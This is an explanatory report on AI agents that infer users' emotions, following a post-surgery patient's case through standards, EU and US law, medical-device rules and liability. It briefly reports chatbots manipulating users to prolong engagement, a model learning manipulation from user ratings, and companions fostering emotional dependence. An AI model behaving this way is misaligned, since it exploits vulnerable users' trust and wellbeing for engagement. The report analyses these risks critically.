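In 2024 IEEE, an international association of engineers, published a standard that does cover the sensing, IEEE 7014-2024. It concerns "emulated empathy", meaning technology that identifies, measures, responds to or simulates emotions and other mental states. The term applies whether or not the machine feels anything. The standard sets out ethical considerations and practices for organisations that design, build or use such systems, so it applies to Ana's hospital as well as to the company that wrote the software.

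The standard is voluntary and mainly covers how an organisation works, so a company could follow it carefully and still sell software that mistakes the effects of coffee for fear. It is more useful as a basis for questioning suppliers. A hospital, for example, could write it into a purchase contract and ask the supplier to show what each emotional inference is for and what happens to patients when an inference is wrong. It is not yet known whether products built to the standard harm fewer people.

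### When safeguards work against each other

Hedging protects against false certainty but can leave a message with no content. If Ana reads that her pulse may be somewhat raised, which may or may not mean something, she has learned nothing she can use. The rewritten message is meant to avoid this by being definite about the measurement and uncertain only about the cause. It is also definite about when to call an ambulance for chest pain, since being unsure whether someone is anxious is no reason to be vague about that.

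The preference for asking over asserting also has exceptions. In another sample conversation from OpenAI, a terrified user believed that aircraft were stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The model's reply took the fear seriously but stated plainly that no aircraft could do that. An open question about what the aircraft wanted would have treated the belief as possibly true. The agent therefore has to recognise whether a belief is a delusion before it can choose the safer style. If it mistakes an unusual but true story for a delusion, its plain statement will be both wrong and insulting.

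Repeated referrals can undermine the comfort an agent offers. One suggestion to see a therapist can help, but the fifth in an evening may make a lonely person feel that even the software is turning them away. An agent can soften this by asking what happened when the person last tried to get help, and by staying in the conversation while they make the call. In the sample about the aircraft, the reply suggested a professional, a friend or a doctor and then offered to keep talking. That offer is probably right for someone in immediate danger, but it prolongs the habit of someone who has talked to the agent every night for a year.

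Better listening raises the same difficulty. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear You in Silence*, studied how counsellors use pauses and built a chatbot that sometimes waited before replying, for instance when a user expressed strong emotion. In an experiment with 50 people, those who talked to it disclosed more and engaged more than those whose chatbot kept a fixed pace. They also found it more humanlike, and in conversations about careers they trusted it more emotionally. Ana might find it much easier to talk to such an agent about her fear of falling, but she would also be more likely to tell it things she would otherwise have told her daughter. A developer can't increase the first effect without causing some of the second.

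## What the law requires and forbids

A therapist in Illinois who lets software "detect emotions or mental states" risks a penalty of up to $10,000 under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*. In New York, a company that offers an AI companion with no system for detecting suicidal thoughts risks a penalty of up to $15,000 a day, the lawyer Adine Mitrani writes in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Both laws took effect in 2025. Lawmakers have restricted emotion inference where they thought it intrusive or unreliable, but required it where they feared a chatbot would overlook someone in danger. The rules for an agent like Ana's depend on what it reads, who supplies it and what the supplier claims it can do.

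### The EU's bans on manipulation

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique substantially impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover.

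According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which do not bind the courts, the ban can apply even if nobody intends the manipulation. It could cover a model that learns to manipulate from user ratings, as the small model in the experiment by Williams and colleagues did. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot meant to encourage healthy habits. The ban applies if the chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes some of them to exercise without rest or water, serious illness is a foreseeable result, and the provider has not taken suitable precautions.

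The harm requirement probably leaves much everyday manipulation legal. A companion app that keeps a user chatting for an extra 80 seconds by saying "one more thing" has hardly caused significant harm. The Commission mentions a companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent, but links that example to outcomes such as suicidal behaviour. The small average rises in loneliness that some trials found might not count as significant harm, although the Commission accepts that psychological harm can build up over time. If an insurer's app persuaded Ana to skip one physiotherapy session, the effect would be short-lived and reversible. Months of cancelled sessions could leave her with a permanently stiff hip, and the ban would be much more likely to apply.

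A second ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, but it does not list distress. Ana might be protected because she is 67, but a frightened 40-year-old who had the same hip replacement probably would not be. The first ban partly closes this gap, because the Commission counts techniques that exploit "psychological vulnerabilities, or situational factors" as manipulative.

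### Emotions read from the body

The AI Act also bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble cites doubts about the science as one reason for the ban, partly because people express emotion differently across cultures and situations. Barrett and colleagues made a similar argument.

The Commission reads the exception narrowly. It limits therapeutic use to medical devices with a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a device meets EU requirements. An employer may not use a digital assistant to measure anxiety from stress readings unless the stress creates a specific danger, such as around hazardous machinery. The ban also covers software intended to detect burnout or depression among staff. A European employer therefore probably couldn't offer stress-triggered prompts like those Howe and colleagues tested, even to staff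 who wanted them, if the system relied on bodily signals.

The ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools doesn't protect patients. It exists because employers and schools have power over workers and students, and the Commission says it doesn't cover care robots or clinicians who use emotion recognition during examinations. If Ana's agent analysed voices on a hospital ward, the hospital would have to take precautions against screening the nurses, but it could screen Ana, even though she depends on the hospital at least as much as the nurses do.

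These rules cover only biometric data. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as AI that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from such data, which comes from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics (European Commission, *Article 3*). Under the Commission's guidelines, this includes heartbeats, facial expressions, voice and typing rhythm, but not the meaning of what someone types.

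So an agent that calls Ana anxious because her pulse is 96 is an emotion recognition system, while one that calls her anxious because she typed "I'm dreading today" is not. This distinction makes some sense, since she has less control over her pulse than over her words. But a language model can infer feelings that a writer was trying to hide, and an employer could run staff emails through one without breaking this ban. Data protection law would still apply. A record that a patient is anxious is probably health data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, whether it came from a watch or a message.

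The definition also leaves out physical states such as pain and fatigue. Rules that apply to "You seem anxious" might therefore not apply to "You seem tired", even if both messages were based on data from the same watch.

### Notice now, stricter requirements later

Since 2 August 2026, organisations have had to tell people when they use emotion recognition on them. The law firm Stephenson Harwood gives "a wearable that infers mood" as an example in its summary of the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The fine for breaking the rule can be up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

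The notice doesn't have to explain what the system is for, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Ana's hospital could comply by stating in one line at set-up that the app recognises emotions. It would not have to tell her on Tuesday morning that the message came from her pulse, or that the software put the chance of anxiety at 0.7.

If Ana had installed a companion app herself, it would be less clear who had to notify her. The Act places this duty on the "deployer", the organisation using the system under its own authority, and does not count people who use AI for personal purposes as deployers. The company that runs the service may well count as one. As the system's provider, it must in any case design the app so that she knows she is talking to AI, unless that is obvious.

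Emotion recognition systems that the ban doesn't cover still count as high-risk and will have to meet requirements for risk management, human oversight and accuracy. Those requirements were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A developer therefore has a reason to launch early, and a public hospital that buys an agent in 2027 might use it for about three years before the requirements apply.

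### American duties to notice

The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) makes it unlawful to offer an AI companion without a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm that a user expresses. When the companion detects either, it must refer the user to a crisis service such as the 988 line.

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a sustained human-like relationship by remembering past conversations, asking "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The message from Ana's agent, "You seem anxious today", is a statement, so it fits this definition less well than the safer version, which ends with "How are you feeling?" On a literal reading, a company could stay outside the law by having its agent tell people how they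 feel instead of asking them, though a court might well reject that reading.

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* law (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies whether the user or the chatbot speaks first. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. The operator must have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicidal content, publish details of that protocol and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Someone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater.

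From July 2027, operators in California must also report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year, but not how many of those went to people at risk or how many people at risk they missed. In the earlier example of a million users, the detector with 99% specificity would produce 11,335 referrals and the one with 99.9% specificity would produce 2,349. Both would reach the same 1,350 people at risk, so an operator using the worse detector would look more vigilant in the state's figures. The law requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the Daily Journal points out that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable.

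In both New York and California, the duty to refer a user to crisis services depends on what the user expresses. Neither provision requires an app to infer suicidal thoughts from a racing pulse or a week spent at home, or to alert a relative or the police.

Other states have followed, and by the middle of 2026 twelve states had companion chatbot laws, all of which require crisis protocols, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Connecticut and Rhode Island extend the protocol to threats against others. The starting dates in Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) and Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) show how much of this legislation has yet to take effect.

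| State | Some of what the 2026 law does | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | Stops AI from presenting itself as a licensed mental health professional | 1 July 2026 |
| Oregon | Requires crisis referrals and annual filings, and lets users sue for $1,000 per violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Washington | Requires hourly reminders for minors and a crisis protocol that includes eating disorders | 1 January 2027 |
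| Nebraska | Requires a crisis protocol, and three-hourly reminders for minors | 1 July 2027 |

New York requires that all users be reminded every three hours that they are talking to AI. California requires these reminders only for minors and adds a suggestion to take a break. The reminders will do little about dependence that builds up in short daily chats. In Kirk's trial, attachment grew over sessions of five to ten minutes, and someone who used an agent that way would never reach three hours.

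Some state laws address emotional dependence directly, but mostly for children. Oregon's law, for example, requires operators to prevent chatbots from simulating emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. The crisis protocol would be the main protection for an isolated adult patient.

### Illinois and the therapist's software

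The Illinois act applies to licensed therapists and to anyone who offers therapy to the public. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping notes, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions by itself, detect clients' emotions or engage in therapeutic communication with them. Therapeutic communication includes offering reassurance in response to distress in a clinical or professional setting. Companies may not offer AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it.

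The ban on detecting emotions has no exception for emergencies. Read literally, it prohibits a psychologist from using software to screen clients' messages for suicidal thoughts between sessions, although New York requires companion apps to look for them.

The act's limits on licensed professionals also don't cover physicians, so they would apply if the hospital's psychologist supervised the agent but not if Ana's surgeon did. The hospital could therefore face more legal risk by choosing the psychologist, who is the person best qualified to judge the agent's remarks about anxiety. General chatbots are mostly exempt too, because the act excludes public self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy.

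### Wellness or treatment

In both the United States and the EU, software becomes a medical device mainly because of what its maker intends it to do. Under US law, devices include products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress excluded from this definition software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also chooses not to regulate low-risk "general wellness" products as devices. Under its guidance, relaxation and stress management count as wellness, but treating an anxiety disorder counts as medical.

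A company does not need FDA review to sell an app that detects stress and offers a breathing exercise. If the company advertises the same app as a treatment for generalised anxiety disorder, the app counts as a medical device. In January 2026 the FDA loosened its guidance on wearables. A wearable that estimates blood pressure can now count as a wellness product, provided the readings are only for wellness.

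Ana's agent would have trouble qualifying, because her hospital gives it to people recovering from surgery and it suggests changing prescribed treatment and contacting a nurse. Congress also excluded some software that supports clinical decisions, but only if it is meant for health professionals and doesn't analyse signals from sensors. That exclusion wouldn't cover advice to a patient based on readings from a watch.

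When the FDA's digital health advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, the agency had not authorised any. Companies that want to treat people face a costly process, but those that make no medical claims can comfort millions without going through it. A company that has tested its product and wants to say so may therefore face more obstacles than one that has done no testing. Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT in 2025 that the cost of meeting FDA requirements was a major reason for closing the app.

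EU law makes a similar distinction. Software for lifestyle and well-being is not a medical device, but software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually is, and it generally needs an outside assessment. AI in such devices will also have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements from 2 August 2028.

### Ana's message under these rules

| The agent | In the EU | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
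| A hospital's, reading a watch | Notice of emotion recognition now, high-risk requirements later, probably medical-device rules | Probably FDA rules; companion laws only if it acts as a companion |
| A hospital's, reading only text | No emotion-recognition rules, but possibly medical-device rules | Possibly FDA rules; companion laws as above |
| A companion app, reading a watch | Notice of emotion recognition now, high-risk requirements later | State crisis protocols; no FDA review if it stays within wellness |
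| A companion app, reading only text | No emotion-recognition rules | State crisis protocols; no FDA review if it makes no medical claims |

The EU's bans on manipulation and its duty to disclose the use of AI apply to all four. In the United States, the rules usually differ most between suppliers, because the companion laws don't depend on how the agent detects emotion. New York's definition of emotion recognition includes text.

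However, a hospital can't be sure the companion laws don't apply to it, because its agent remembers Ana, asks how she is and may talk to her every morning for months. The privacy association IAPP warns that a company using a chatbot to build engagement "may easily stray" into the scope of Washington's law.

Hardly any of these rules depend on whether Ana was in fact anxious. The AI Act's high-risk requirements and medical-device review come closest, because both involve accuracy. But the high-risk requirements do not apply yet, and a supplier can avoid medical-device review by making more modest claims about its product.

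### Who could be liable

The agent might tell Ana she is anxious when she has a blood clot, leading her to do a breathing exercise instead of calling an ambulance. She or her family could try to sue the developer for a defective product, or the hospital for choosing the agent carelessly or failing to supervise it. A nurse who saw the agent's label and dismissed her breathlessness could also be at fault. In each case, they would have to show that the mistake changed the outcome, for example because she would otherwise have called in time.

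The case would be harder if the agent had said nothing, because the developer could argue that Ana was no worse off than a patient without an agent. That argument is weaker if the hospital told her the agent would watch for complications, or if nurses stopped phoning because they relied on it.

A company doesn't automatically violate the AI companion laws when its software misses a suicidal crisis. New York requires reasonable efforts and California requires a protocol, but neither requires the software to detect every crisis. California's law leaves other legal claims open, and families have brought such claims. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product-liability claims against Character.AI over her son's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case did not establish what such an app must detect. Jonathan Gavalas's father alleges that Google's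 systems flagged his son 38 times, so the alleged failure in that case is in the response rather than in detection.

A new EU directive on product liability will strengthen claims over software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It allows compensation for medically recognised psychological harm. A claimant needn't prove that the maker was careless, only that a defect caused the damage, and courts can sometimes presume a defect or its effect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers manufacturers, so a claim that a hospital used the agent badly would still depend on national law. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made claims over careless use of AI easier to prove.

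False alarms are much harder to sue over. If Ana skips physiotherapy on the agent's advice and recovers a week late, her loss is small and hard to trace to the agent. If an alert sends her daughter rushing over in tears, there may be no loss that a court would recognise. A false alarm that leads to a police shooting or a needless hospital stay is serious enough for a claim, but the company can blame the officers or doctors who made the later decisions.

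This imbalance gives companies a legal reason to set their thresholds for intervening too low. That does little damage when the agent only shows a helpline number, but it could do a lot if the agent calls the police.
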